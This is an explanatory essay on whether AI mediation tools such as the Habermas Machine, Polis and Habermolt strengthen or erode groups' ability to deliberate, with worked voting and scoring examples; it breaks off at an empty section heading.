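# How AI mediation of group discussion affects people's ability to deliberate

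## What deliberation is and what it would mean to lose the ability

Deliberation is discussion in which people give reasons, listen and weigh evidence to reach a shared judgement. Juries, citizens' assemblies, school boards and neighbours with a common problem all deliberate. AI systems now do parts of this work, such as summarising discussions, prompting members who have kept quiet, and writing statements that groups adopt as their own. It is not yet clear whether groups that rely on these systems become better or worse at deliberating without them, partly because "better" can mean several things.

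Suppose twelve residents have to agree on a traffic scheme for their street. In one version, they spend an evening in the school hall. A shopkeeper worries about deliveries, a father wants the road closed to through traffic, and someone points out that the council counted the cars during the school holidays. One resident keeps a list of who wants to speak. People get irritable, two change their minds, and by ten o'clock all twelve are willing to sign a paragraph that would close the road but let delivery vans in before nine.

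In the other version, each resident types an opinion at home, and an AI system drafts a statement that all of them might accept. They type objections, the system revises the draft, and they approve it. Assume the final wording is the same, including the detail about the vans, so the residents get the same scheme with much less effort. Next spring the twelve argue over parking, this time without an AI system. How well they handle that dispute may depend on how they settled the earlier one.

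Definitions of deliberation differ slightly on whether it includes making a decision. The Alan Turing Institute's *Deliberative Values* quotes a minimal definition, "mutual communication that involves weighing and reflecting on preferences, values, and interests", and keeps deliberation separate from the decision that follows it. The Scottish Government (2024) uses a list of hallmarks from the scholar Oliver Escobar that includes the decision, along with seeking evidence, giving and taking public reasons, and perhaps changing one's preferences. "Shared judgement" falls between these definitions, because it can be a decision but can also be an agreement on exactly where the group's members differ.

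Deliberative capacity is what people can do in deliberation, individually and as a group, without outside help. The definition excludes outside help because people usually deliberate without it. Green, Kingzette and Neblo point out in *Deliberative Democracy and Political Decision-Making* that ordinary citizens frequently deliberate in informal settings, where nobody runs the discussion.

A facilitator guides how a group discusses without deciding what it concludes. The resident with the speaking list was doing a little of this; a trained facilitator also watches the time, draws out quieter people and notices when someone is close to tears. An AI mediator is an AI system that does part of a facilitator's or a group's work, such as prompting, summarising or drafting a statement of common ground. Drafting goes further than facilitation in the strict sense, because whoever chooses the words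 influences the conclusion. The typed version of the traffic scheme is also an example of caucus mediation, in which participants deal separately with the mediator and not with each other. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) uses that term for the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts a group statement from written opinions and revises it in response to written critiques.

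### The decision, the discussion and what remains

A group can reach a good decision without a good discussion. Suppose twelve neighbours meet to agree on a traffic scheme. A retired engineer could dictate a sound one while the other eleven stay silent. All twelve could also listen and reason well, but close the wrong road because they relied on a car count taken during a holiday. Neither the scheme nor the quality of the discussion shows whether the residents could deliberate again by themselves. If a skilled outsider kept the discussion on track, they might not be able to.

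Tessler and colleagues recognise that deliberative quality has a process side, such as whether people give reasons, and an outcome side, such as whether the views within a group end up consistent with one another. Both sides describe a single deliberation. Research on computers in education provides useful terms for what lasts beyond it. Salomon, in *Cognitive Effects With and Of Computer Technology*, separated effects *with* a computer, meaning how much better a person performs while working in partnership with it, from effects *of* the computer, meaning the lasting mental residue of that partnership. Perkins (1993) described that residue as spinoff effects that occur without the technology. In plainer terms, the distinction is between aided performance, how well people do with the tool, and unaided performance, how well they do without it.

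The distinction makes some cases hard to judge. *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?*, a 2026 paper from DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, considers a tool that yields a measurably better recommendation that participants understand but could not have produced themselves. DemocracyNext offers no general answer on how to judge such a tool, but insists that the judgement take account of participants' abilities, and names seven of them.

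### Dependence and forgone learning

Dependence means that a group that has used a tool does worse without it than if it had never used it. Forgone learning is skill that a group didn't gain because the tool did the work that would have been practice. To illustrate the difference with invented scores, suppose an examiner marks groups out of 100 on how well they deliberate without help, before and after a year, and every group starts at 60.

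| What the group did during the year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Did not meet | 60 | 60 |
| Met every month without help | 60 | 70 |
| Met every month with an AI mediator and lost skill | 60 | 50 |
| Met every month with an AI mediator and gained a little | 60 | 62 |

The group that fell to 50 is dependent on the mediator. It would still score 60 if it had done nothing for a year. The group that rose to 62 has lost nothing, and a before-and-after comparison would show a modest improvement. But it would have reached 70 if it had held the same twelve meetings without the mediator, and the missing 8 points are forgone learning. That shortfall shows up only in a comparison with groups that practised unaided. Both mediated groups might score 80 with the mediator running, so measuring aided performance would reveal neither problem.

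The phrase "had it never used it" could refer to either of two baselines. In this example, dependence means falling below the group that did not meet, and forgone learning means falling below the group that met unaided. Which comparison a town council should use depends on what the residents would have done without the mediator. If they would have met anyway, the fair standard is 70, and the mediator left the group at 62 worse off. If nobody would have organised a meeting, the fair standard is 60, and the group came out slightly ahead.

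A fall in score doesn't prove dependence by itself either. DemocracyNext compares deliberative capacity to a muscle, which weakens when people stop using it. If groups that never met fell from 60 to 55 over the year, the mediator would account for only half of the drop from 60 to 50.

### Complementary and competitive tools

In the magazine Nautilus, David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, proposed sorting tools by whether people keep the skill they gained after the tool is gone. He calls the abacus complementary because expert users eventually learn to picture the beads and can calculate without the frame. He calls mechanical calculators and satellite navigation competitive because they make us better at arithmetic and finding our way while we have them, but when we lose them "we are no better than when we started".

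Krakauer's wording is milder than many later versions. The philosopher John Danaher, in an essay for the IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of new technology, wrote "no better (and possibly worse)". DemocracyNext calls a tool competitive if capacity degrades once the tool is gone. On the invented scores, Krakauer's phrase fits ending at 60, which is forgone learning, while DemocracyNext's fits ending at 50, which is dependence. The stricter usage is more convenient. It calls a tool competitive if removing it leaves the user's ability reduced, and complementary if the ability stays intact or improves. Oddly, this makes the mediator behind the score of 62 complementary even though its users gave up 8 points, so the label is not enough to judge whether a group should have used it.

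A more practical weakness is that nobody can classify a tool by inspecting it, because the same AI summary might let one group avoid thinking and give another something to argue with. DemocracyNext accepts that the distinction is empirical and that many technologies have not been tested, so it reasons about the likely effect of each. It expects participants to lose almost nothing from transcription and translation, and to lose a little practice from a first-pass summary in exchange for speed or reach. It argues that handing over the work of making sense of a discussion would defeat the purpose of the exercise. These are sensible guesses, but only a withdrawal test, which takes the tool away and compares its users with other groups, can confirm them.

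Danaher's deeper objections are that tools lie on a spectrum, with some fitting neither of Krakauer's types, and that tools change which tasks people need to do. Danaher thinks better with a pen and notepad, for example, but will never outgrow them and does not feel replaced by them. Someone with a to-do list no longer has to search their memory, but does have to write, keep and consult the list. On this view, gaining a new skill may make up for losing an old one, as when a calculator weakens someone's mental arithmetic but lets them do harder mathematics.

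That probably applies less to deliberation than to arithmetic, because the residents will still have to deal with disputes in places where no mediator is running. Danaher also takes seriously the philosopher Evan Selinger's argument that some activities, such as sending a message of affection, have value because a person consciously performs them, and lose that value when software performs them instead. Exchanging reasons with a neighbour may well be another such activity.

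### Capacity that a group holds together

Some of the twelve residents' ability to deliberate belongs to the group as a whole. They have learned who will keep the speaking list, that the shopkeeper goes quiet when annoyed, and that nobody will hold an objection against the person who made it. These habits, roles and trust can survive the departure of a member or two, but twelve skilled strangers would have to build them from scratch.

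DemocracyNext treats deliberation as a group activity that draws on collective as well as individual skills. It extends the point to whole societies, which need people able to train facilitators and run assemblies. It relies on argument and practitioners' experience, and reports no experiment that isolates the capacity a group holds in common. The idea still matters for AI mediation. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that caucus mediation protects people from social pressure but limits the trust, empathy and reciprocity that they would build face to face. They leave open whether a good proposal needs these things, but warn that a policy with support in principle may fail in practice if participants don't trust each other. Residents who type to a mediator for a year might each become clearer about their own views without getting any better, as a group, at handling a quarrel, and testing them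 individually would not reveal the group's lack of progress.

### Practice as a purpose of self-government

According to an old idea in political theory, one purpose of self-government is to improve the people who take part. On this view, the residents' abilities matter as well as the soundness of their traffic scheme. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that jury service and parish office educated English shopkeepers and clerks by requiring each of them "to weigh interests not his own". He called this a "school of public spirit" and thought that even rare participation did some good.

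Mill's argument is strongest when he grants that a good despot governs perfectly, with just courts, light taxes and the best people in every post. Even then, one person of superhuman energy manages the affairs of "a mentally passive people", who have no reason to think about public questions because their thinking changes nothing. A perfect AI mediator could likewise deliver excellent results to people who did little of the work. But the despot's subjects had no say, whereas the residents can criticise the draft and vote it down. How much practice they get at deliberating depends on whether they actually criticise it.

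Carole Pateman's *Participation and Democratic Theory* (1970) turned Mill's thought into a general theory. She held that the major function of participation is to educate, and that people learn to participate by participating. A democratic system therefore develops its members' capacities as well as producing decisions, and members bring those capacities to later decisions. Pateman expected the workplace to be the most important place for this learning, because adults spend so much of their lives there.

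At least one careful study counts against the expectation that practice in one setting spreads to another. In *Does workplace experience enhance political participation?*, Adman (2008) followed a nationally representative panel of Swedes over time and found no effect of civic practice at work on political participation. Earlier studies had found one, but they compared different people at a single moment, and Adman suspects that this design exaggerated the effect. His result is weaker evidence about deliberative skill, because he measured how active people were in politics, not how well they reasoned together.

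There is also a moral objection to putting participants' education first. Most of the people a public decision affects take no part in the deliberation. Tessler and colleagues describe the American consultations on how to allocate donated kidneys, which took twenty years to produce a formula that doctors and patient groups widely praised. Patients on the waiting list had much more to gain from a faster answer than from the deliberators' personal growth.

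### Substitution or more practice

Two opposing hypotheses about AI mediation follow from this. The substitution hypothesis is that the mediator does the work that would have exercised people's abilities, so those abilities fade or never form. In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) favour AI support but warn that over-reliance could "erode the very capacities deliberation should cultivate". They worry more about software that writes the agreement itself than about software that finds agreement among statements people have written. The wider evidence on thinking skills is suggestive at most. In *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026) surveyed more than 500 empirical studies and still described the idea that generative AI erodes higher-order abilities as a hypothesis.

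The practice hypothesis starts from the fact that few people get to take part in formal deliberation. Enríquez and colleagues say a typical citizens' assembly has 50 to 200 people. Tessler and colleagues note that the educative benefits of a deliberative poll, in which a representative sample discusses an issue before pollsters measure its views again, reach only those who take part. Cheaper mediation could include many more people. Software can also provide practice directly. In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) built a system in which users draft a policy, hear recorded clips of people explaining their views, and see how predicted support changes as they revise. In a trial with 44 students, those who could hear people's reasons reported better perspective-taking than those who saw only the level of support, and their statements acknowledged more points of view. However, the students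 wrote those statements while using the system, so the trial doesn't show what they could do afterwards without it.

Both hypotheses could be true at once. In the invented scores, a group that practises unaided gains 10 points and a mediated group gains 2. If cheap mediation lets six groups meet where only one would have, the total gain is 12 points instead of 10, spread over six times as many people. But if each mediated group loses 10 points, as the dependent group did, the total is a loss of 60 points.

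## How AI mediators work and which tasks they take over

Whether an AI mediator replaces a group's practice at deliberating or adds to it depends partly on which tasks it leaves to the members. Listing the tasks in a deliberation and marking who does each one while the tool is running shows which abilities the members don't practise. A description of what people do during a session is usually enough for this, without access to the software.

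The residents' evening in the school hall provides a workable list of tasks: forming a view and giving reasons, sharing out speaking time, listening and answering, checking facts, finding a compromise, writing it down, objecting to the draft and deciding. A list that researchers drew up for another purpose offers a useful check. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) describes a survey in which people read about some of twelve tasks, each randomly attributed to AI tools or to humans. The tasks included translating, checking facts, highlighting key arguments and acting out an opposing perspective.

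When software takes over a task, people lose practice only if they would otherwise have done it themselves. In an ordinary meeting one or two people do the writing, so a tool that drafts the statement takes drafting practice only from them.

### The Habermas Machine step by step

The Habermas Machine is a good case to start with because its developers published both its workings and a large set of experiments. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes its two language models. One writes statements, and the other, a personalised reward model, predicts how much a particular person would agree with a statement, given what that person has written. The researchers made both by further training versions of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model, on material from earlier groups.

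Members work in groups of about five and spend roughly fifteen minutes on each question. Each member has five minutes to write an opinion in private, and the average opinion is 65 words long. The writing model turns the opinions into sixteen candidate statements. The reward model predicts how each member would rank all sixteen, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The system runs this simulated election several times to produce several winning statements. The members then rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's favourite.

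Each member writes a critique of the group's favourite statement, again in private. The system generates new statements from the original opinions, the favourite and the critiques, and the members rank those too. Finally, they choose between the original favourite and the top-ranked new statement.

To predict a ranking, the reward model gives each statement a score for each member. The researchers fitted these scores to people's real choices with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that someone prefers statement S to statement T depends only on the gap between the two scores:

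P(S preferred to T) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of S − score of T))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of one point gives 73%. The system then discards the scores and keeps only the resulting order of the statements. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues explain that adding up scores would assume that one person's strength of feeling can be compared directly with another's. It might also reward people who exaggerate.

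### A vote among five members

Suppose five residents have typed their opinions about a road, and the system has produced three candidate group statements. The first is to close the road to through traffic, the second is to close it but let delivery vans in before nine, and the third is to keep it open and add speed humps. The reward model predicts how each resident would rank the three statements.

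| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Father | Closure | Vans before nine | Humps |
| Cyclist | Closure | Vans before nine | Humps |
| Shopkeeper | Humps | Vans before nine | Closure |
| Courier | Humps | Vans before nine | Closure |
| Engineer | Vans before nine | Humps | Closure |

The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which begins by comparing the candidates in pairs. Three of the five members prefer the van compromise to closure, and a different three prefer it to humps, so it wins both comparisons 3–2 and is selected. If only first choices counted, the van compromise would come last, and closure and humps would tie with two votes each.

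Tessler and colleagues chose the Schulze method, a voting rule that stops near-identical candidates from splitting the vote, which is useful because a language model can easily produce the same idea twice in different words. Suppose it wrote a second version of the humps statement, and the courier liked that version slightly better. If only first choices counted, the support for humps would split and closure would win. Under the Schulze method, the van compromise would still beat every other statement 3–2.

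Sometimes no candidate beats all the others. Suppose nine members prefer closure to vans by 7–2, vans to humps by 6–3, and humps to closure by 5–4. The Schulze method compares candidates by the chains of victories between them, where a chain's strength is the lowest winning vote count in it. Closure beats vans and vans beats humps, so closure has a chain to humps with a strength of 6, while humps beats closure directly with a strength of 5. Closure beats vans directly with a strength of 7, while the only chain from vans to closure goes through humps and has a strength of 5. Closure wins because it has the stronger chain against both other candidates.

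The result depends on the reward model's predictions. If the model wrongly predicted that the engineer would rank closure first, vans second and humps third, closure would beat both rivals 3–2, and this one error in five predictions would change the statement the residents receive. Tessler and colleagues warn that such errors may be more common for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. The members' own rankings and critiques are the main safeguard, but members can only rank the statements they are given.

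### What the members still do

The five residents read a van compromise that the system has already found. In the school hall, someone would have had to suggest it, probably after an argument with the shopkeeper. The list of tasks shows where else the two meetings differ.

| Task | In the school hall | With the Habermas Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Form a view and give reasons | Every resident who speaks | Every member, in writing |
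| Share out speaking time | The resident with the list | Nobody needs to |
| Listen and answer | All the residents | Nobody |
| Check facts | Whoever spots a mistake | Nobody, unless a critique raises it |
| Find a compromise | The residents together | The system |
| Write the wording | One or two residents | The system |
| Object to the draft | Any resident who speaks up | Every member, in writing |
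| Decide | All the residents | All the members, by ranking |

The Habermas Machine gives people more practice at some abilities than a town hall meeting does. It asks every member for a reasoned opinion and a critique, whereas a quiet resident can sit through a meeting without giving a reason for anything. Members also have to judge whether a paragraph covers their concern, which is a useful skill in any negotiation over wording.

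The participants never address one another. They read other people's reasons only after the system has blended them into a statement, not in the original words. They don't have to answer an objection while the person who made it waits, and they don't notice when someone goes quiet because everyone is typing at home.

### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues studied 5,734 people in the UK, most of them recruited through an online research platform, and gave them questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. They gave these mediators some training and promised them a bonus for each statement that the group preferred. Members preferred the system's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The system's statements were longer, at about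 126 words against 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

This is a modest lead over amateurs. The experiment left out the critique stage, so the human mediators couldn't ask people what still bothered them and try again, as a professional would. A current language model would probably write better drafts than Chinchilla did, so the exact margin is of little use to someone choosing a system today.

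The critiques led to statements that members liked better. In the three main sets of groups, members preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether people simply favour whatever they have worked on longest, the researchers ran a further experiment in which some of the later statements did not use the critiques. Groups still gave higher rankings to the statements that used their critiques.

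Agreement within groups also rose. The researchers measured it as the percentage of members on one side of an issue minus the percentage on the other, so a group of five that splits four to one scores 60 and a unanimous group scores 100. The average score rose by about eight points. If one member of a group of five joins the majority, the score rises by 40 points, so the average change is equivalent to about one such switch for every five discussions. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

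In a comparison condition, 372 people rated each other's written opinions instead of group statements. Their level of agreement didn't change, so reading others' opinions was not enough to bring them together. None of the groups had a conversation, so the experiments didn't test whether the system brings people together better than conversation does. An exploratory analysis also found similar convergence in rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement. The researchers suggest that caucus mediation itself may cause the convergence, whether the mediator is a person or an AI.

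Tessler and colleagues also checked whether the system simply sided with the majority. They estimated that first drafts of the group statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, which matched the minority's average share of the group, and that revised drafts gave them 0.36. Members' own views still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. Agreement also rose in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, demographically representative of the UK, who met for three weekly one-hour sessions. The assembly did not include the expert testimony that such assemblies usually have.

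These experiments measured people's positions and their opinions of the statements, but didn't test whether anyone had become better or worse at deliberating without the system.

### Whether this counts as deliberation

Several critics say that what the Habermas Machine does isn't deliberation. DemocracyNext writes that one would be "hard-pressed to call it deliberation at all". In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that people who interact only with a machine miss the social part of the process. He thinks much of deliberation's democratic value comes from the friction that the system avoids, because disagreement and emotion help people understand the values behind a position. He also points out that the experiments didn't measure whether participants came to respect or trust each other more.

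Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, makes the critique most relevant to people's ability to deliberate. He counts only four times when members act, all in private, two to write and two to evaluate. (The final choice between two statements is a fifth.) Members never defend an opinion to someone who disagrees, so the process makes their skill in arguing and giving reasons to each other unnecessary. He also objects that the system treats agreement as the required result. Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher it is named after, held that people should enter a discussion open to agreement, but accepted that they might not reach it. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, also questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces.

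Some of these criticisms are weaker than others. Palomo Hernández says the system maximises the group's total satisfaction, but he takes this from a 2022 predecessor that added up predicted scores, whereas the 2024 system counts rankings. He also says it treats people's preferences as fixed before the process starts, yet many participants changed their positions. On agreement, Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record a disagreement, for example by saying that the group agrees on one point and differs on another. But his central observation, that members never argue with each other, accurately describes the procedure.

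In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues accept that caucus mediation gives up some of the trust that people build face to face, but they consider it an empirical question whether a good and lasting agreement needs that trust. One of their two defenses of the design is that it frees members from social pressure, since they can give their views anonymously. In surveys after the 2024 experiments, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view, and they usually felt they had influenced the outcome.

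Their other defence is scale, because a comparison limited to the people in the room ignores what everyone else loses by being left out. No human could merge a thousand written opinions into one statement. A language model might, or it could work in stages. In the paper's example, 1,000 residents sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then among the tables in each cluster of ten, and then among the clusters.

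The argument from scale is convincing for people who would otherwise have no say, but less so for the twelve residents, who can fit in a school hall. The tested groups had at most five members giving opinions, and Tessler and colleagues consider human mediators competitive at that size. Even in the imagined consultation of 1,000, the ten people at each table could talk to one another first, and the software could then merge the tables' conclusions. That would keep most of the benefit of scale and much of the practice in deliberating. Tessler and colleagues list alternatives to strict caucus mediation as a subject for future research.

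### Maps of opinion

In Polis, participants submit short statements and vote on each other's, and no one, human or machine, has to draft a compromise. The software treats each person's votes as a row of numbers, groups people whose rows are similar, and draws a map of the groups. It also picks out statements on which the groups agree or divide.

Suppose the residents vote on three statements: cars go too fast, the road should close, and the parking spaces should stay. The father agrees with the first two and rejects the third, so his row is +1, +1, −1. The shopkeeper's row is +1, −1, +1. If half the street votes like the father and half like the shopkeeper, the map shows two clusters of residents, all of whom think cars go too fast. The residents can start from that agreement, but they still have to find a scheme.

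Because Polis users vote instead of writing replies, thousands can take part without anyone having to read everything. But according to Tessler and colleagues, votes on separate statements capture little of people's reasoning. DemocracyNext adds that text-based tools lose tone of voice, facial expression and body language. It thinks Polis can be a helpful complement to a deliberative forum, and worries mainly about people using Polis without one.

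Researchers and practitioners also disagree about whether automated opinion mapping helps participants. Enríquez and colleagues include automatic summarising and clustering among the mechanisms that support human reflection without replacing it, but they mainly have in mind thousands of contributions that trained staff would otherwise have to sort. Speaking about assemblies, a facilitator quoted by DemocracyNext calls clustering ideas into themes "the heart of the process". Other practitioners told the organisation that participants lose energy when AI takes over this work. Both positions are reasonable for the settings they describe, because members of a small assembly can sort the ideas themselves and learn from doing so, whereas participants in a consultation of 10,000 would not do the sorting anyway.

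### Moderators that manage the turns

On the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, groups of ideally 8 to 15 people hold a live spoken discussion with no human moderator. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, report that more than 30,000 people used the platform between 2018 and 2025. The software manages the order of speakers and the agenda, privately nudges people who haven't spoken, and can suggest an argument that the group has barely discussed. The process doesn't usually ask participants to reach a consensus or to persuade each other.

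Its builders use fewer interventions than the technology allows because they want the moderation to stay neutral. They hope that a group without a moderator figure will take responsibility for its conversation. That is plausible for the content of the discussion, which the members have to supply, but less clear for the procedure. A quiet member who responds to a nudge practises speaking up, but because the nudge is private, the other members get no practice at noticing who has been left out.

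DemocracyNext objects to the platform giving everyone the same speaking time and cutting them off when it runs out. Some people need longer to make a point, and sometimes two people need a quick back-and-forth to clear up a misunderstanding. A facilitator in its network thought that rigid turns could make some participants anxious or leave them feeling silenced. Software could become more flexible, but the organisation's larger concern is that democracies need more citizens who can facilitate, and people will not learn to do this by watching software manage a speaking queue. Gelauff and colleagues acknowledge that people who meet in person bond over coffee and shared meals, and that the developers haven't been able to reproduce this online.

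### Software that rewrites messages

Some AI mediators reword participants' messages. One kind suggests a calmer version of a message before its writer sends it. Enríquez and colleagues recommend flagging potentially offensive language and offering alternative phrasings, as long as this doesn't suppress real disagreement. Another kind, which DemocracyNext calls an "F-bomb translator", softens a harsh message on its way to the recipient.

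A resident who types "you obviously don't care about children" and sees an AI mediator's suggested alternative can compare the versions and decide what to send. This may teach them some tact, though someone who accepts every suggestion unread will learn very little. If the software instead changes the message in transit, the sender doesn't have to find better words and the recipient doesn't have to cope with the original ones. DemocracyNext accepts that softening messages may prevent escalation in volatile online forums, but thinks that in a deliberative setting it may make people less tolerant of friction.

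DemocracyNext classes a tool as competitive if it turns a participant's rough notes into a polished argument, because the participant then presents reasoning that the software supplied.

### Agents that deliberate in a person's place

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website of the same name where an AI agent, a program that can act without step-by-step instructions, takes the user's place for most of the discussion process. The agent interviews the user and stores what it learns in a text file. At intervals the user sets, it checks the open discussions, joins those for which its notes seem sufficient, and writes an opinion in the user's name.

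The agent also ranks the candidate statements and may add one of its own. The Schulze method picks the winner from the agents' rankings, and the result updates whenever an agent adds a statement or a user edits something. The user can correct the stored notes, the opinion or the ranking at any time. A weekly email highlights the agent's action that seems most likely to have misrepresented the user.

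Only 8 of the 91 people whose agents had submitted opinions through the site's own service had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, or they may not have looked. The agents also seem to fall back on a common style. Opinions they wrote from stored notes had an average similarity score of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the topic, though the interview figure comes from only 33 opinions. In the most extreme case, 36 of the 54 opinions in a discussion opened with the same phrase.

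Low and colleagues recognise that deliberation is supposed to change people's preferences as well as combine them, and that most of the process on Habermolt happens while the user is absent. A user who reads the winning statement might still reconsider their preferences. The researchers say they cannot yet tell from the site whether this happens often enough to matter.

### Seven capacities

DemocracyNext's July 2026 paper divides the ability to deliberate into seven capacities, which it calls muscles. Self-reflection means examining one's own values and beliefs. Reasoning means engaging critically with evidence and expertise. Dialogue means listening, responding, taking turns and giving reasons. Vulnerability means being willing to share feelings, sit through conflict and be affected by other people's experiences. Collaboration means moving from individual reasoning to a shared judgement.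 Imagination means picturing alternatives clearly enough to discuss them. Facilitation means guiding a discussion so that it is productive and includes everyone.

The organisation based the list on years of practice and on comments from other practitioners and academics. It says the list isn't exhaustive and the capacities overlap. The executive summary of *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) gives examples for each capacity of AI uses that would compete with it and uses that would complement it. The table here is arranged by tool instead, and shows how much members exercise each capacity while using that tool. It assumes that the group uses only the tool, with no meeting before or after.

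| Capacity | Habermas Machine | Polis | Stanford platform | Message rewriting | Habermolt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | Yes, in writing | A little, by voting | Yes | Partly, if the writer weighs the suggestion | Partly, in the interview |
| Reasoning | Partly; members give reasons but hear no experts | A little | Yes | Yes | Little after the interview |
| Dialogue | No | No | Yes, except turn-taking | Partly; software supplies the tact | No |
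| Vulnerability | No | No | Partly; people meet on screen | Less than in an unfiltered exchange | No |
| Collaboration | Partly; members criticise and rank drafts | Little; software finds the pattern | Partly; no shared conclusion required | Yes | No |
| Imagination | Partly; members can propose ideas | Partly; members can submit ideas | Yes | Yes | Little; the agent can write proposals |
| Facilitation | No | No | Little; software runs the queue and agenda | Partly; software calms the exchange | No |

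These entries are inferred from how each tool works, and nobody has measured them. Some would also depend on how a group uses the tool. Residents who looked at a Polis map and then argued about it in person would exercise all seven capacities, and the map might even improve their discussion. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the Habermas Machine could produce a first draft, which a facilitator could then ask the group to critique.

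At most citizens' assemblies a professional facilitates the discussion, so replacing that person with software may take no practice away from the members. It would take practice away from a group like the twelve residents, who had been running their own meetings. Facilitation may therefore not be the largest loss, even though every tool in the table takes over at least some of it.

A "yes" in the table means only that members do the work themselves. People can do something for years without improving, so showing that a tool improves an ability requires measuring that ability.

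## How to measure a group's ability to deliberate

After a mediated discussion, it is easiest to measure whether people liked it and whether they now agree, but neither reveals much about how well they can deliberate on their own. Participants may like a statement because the AI mediator spared them an argument. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) argues that the Habermas Machine's high rankings from participants show that it found wording they could accept. Participants could give those rankings whether or not they had reasoned their way to common ground.

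Agreement is also an ambiguous sign of good deliberation, because people can converge for bad reasons, such as giving way to whoever sounds most confident. A group whose members still disagree but know exactly why may have deliberated better than one that agreed on a statement. *Deliberative Distortions*, a study of 21 deliberative polls, treats homogenisation, in which a group's views become more alike, as a possible distortion alongside polarisation and domination.

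*Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) sets four requirements for a good measure. It should rest on a theory of deliberation, record observable behaviour, work in different settings, and be clear enough that two coders give the same score. To measure a group's ability to deliberate, it must also record behaviour that is the members' own, so the measures below should be taken in a session on a new topic with the AI tool switched off.

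### The Discourse Quality Index

The Discourse Quality Index (DQI) is a coding scheme for scoring transcripts. Steenbergen and colleagues derived it from Habermas's account of ideal discussion. Coders take one speech at a time and score it on seven dimensions, considering only the parts that contain a demand, meaning a proposal about what the group should or shouldn't do.

| Dimension | How coders score it |
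|---|---|
| Participation | 0 if an interruption disturbs the speaker, 1 if not |
| Level of justification | 0 for no reason, 1 for a reason with no clear link to the demand, 2 for one complete justification, 3 for two or more |
| Content of justification | 0 for a group's own interest, 1 for neutral, 2 for the common good (the greatest number or the worst off) |
| Respect for groups | 0 for only negative remarks about the people a policy would help, 1 for neither negative nor positive, 2 for at least one positive remark |
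| Respect for demands | The same scale, applied to other people's proposals |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0 for ignoring them, 1 for belittling them, 2 for acknowledging them neutrally, 3 for valuing them |
| Constructive politics | 0 for holding a position, 1 for a compromise that belongs to some other debate, 2 for a compromise on the issue at hand |

The scheme needs small changes for online chat, where nobody can interrupt. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) replaced the participation score with an engagement score, which is 1 if a message responds to what others have said and 0 if it doesn't. They used this version to test whether a group's discussion improves when its members first talk to a chatbot that guides them in self-reflection.

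Suppose the shopkeeper has just typed that closing the road would stop deliveries. The father replies, "We should close the road. That's all there is to it." The engineer replies, "Good point about deliveries. If we let vans in before nine, the shop gets its stock. If we close the road after that, children can walk home without cars cutting through, and the whole street is better off."

| Dimension | Father | Engineer |
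|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0 | 1 |
| Level of justification | 0 | 3 |
| Content of justification | 1 | 2 |
| Respect for groups | 1 | 1 |
| Respect for demands | 1 | 1 |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0 | 3 |
| Constructive politics | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 13 |

The group score is the average of the two messages, (3 + 13) / 2 = 8. The engineer mentions both the shop's interest and the street's, so coders can record more than one code for content, but this example uses only the highest. The father gets three points just for being neutral.

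A group's score depends on how it is averaged. If the father posts his message three times, the average over messages falls to 5.5, but averaging each person's messages first and then averaging the people still gives 8. Li and colleagues used the average over messages as their main measure and the average over people as a check. An evaluator should choose one in advance, because a tool that makes some people more talkative can change the average over messages without changing how well anyone argues.

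Steenbergen and colleagues tested the original scheme on a 1998 House of Commons debate about women's issues. Two of them separately coded the 56 relevant speeches and agreed on 461 of 504 judgements, or 91%. Agreement was lower, at 73%, on the level of justification, probably the dimension that matters most for reasoning. Some dimensions also raised the overall figure because every speech received the same score on them. For instance, no speaker complained of an interruption or offered a compromise.

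A DQI score of 8 has no meaning by itself. Bächtiger and Lindell note that research has not produced thresholds for high and low deliberative quality, so the index is useful mainly for comparing groups that discuss the same topic under the same conditions.

Steenbergen and colleagues note that the DQI doesn't measure speakers' sincerity, humour, tone or body language, or whether the substance of their arguments is good. The DQI also doesn't score clarifying questions, because they contain no demand, even though a resident who asks whether the council counted cars during the school holidays may do more for the discussion than anyone else.

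Adding the dimensions into one score can also hide differences between them. In the few Commons speeches where coders could score all the forms of respect, respect for demands tended to fall as the other dimensions rose, so Steenbergen and colleagues left it out of their combined index. Reporting each dimension as well as the total is safer.

### The Deliberative Reason Index

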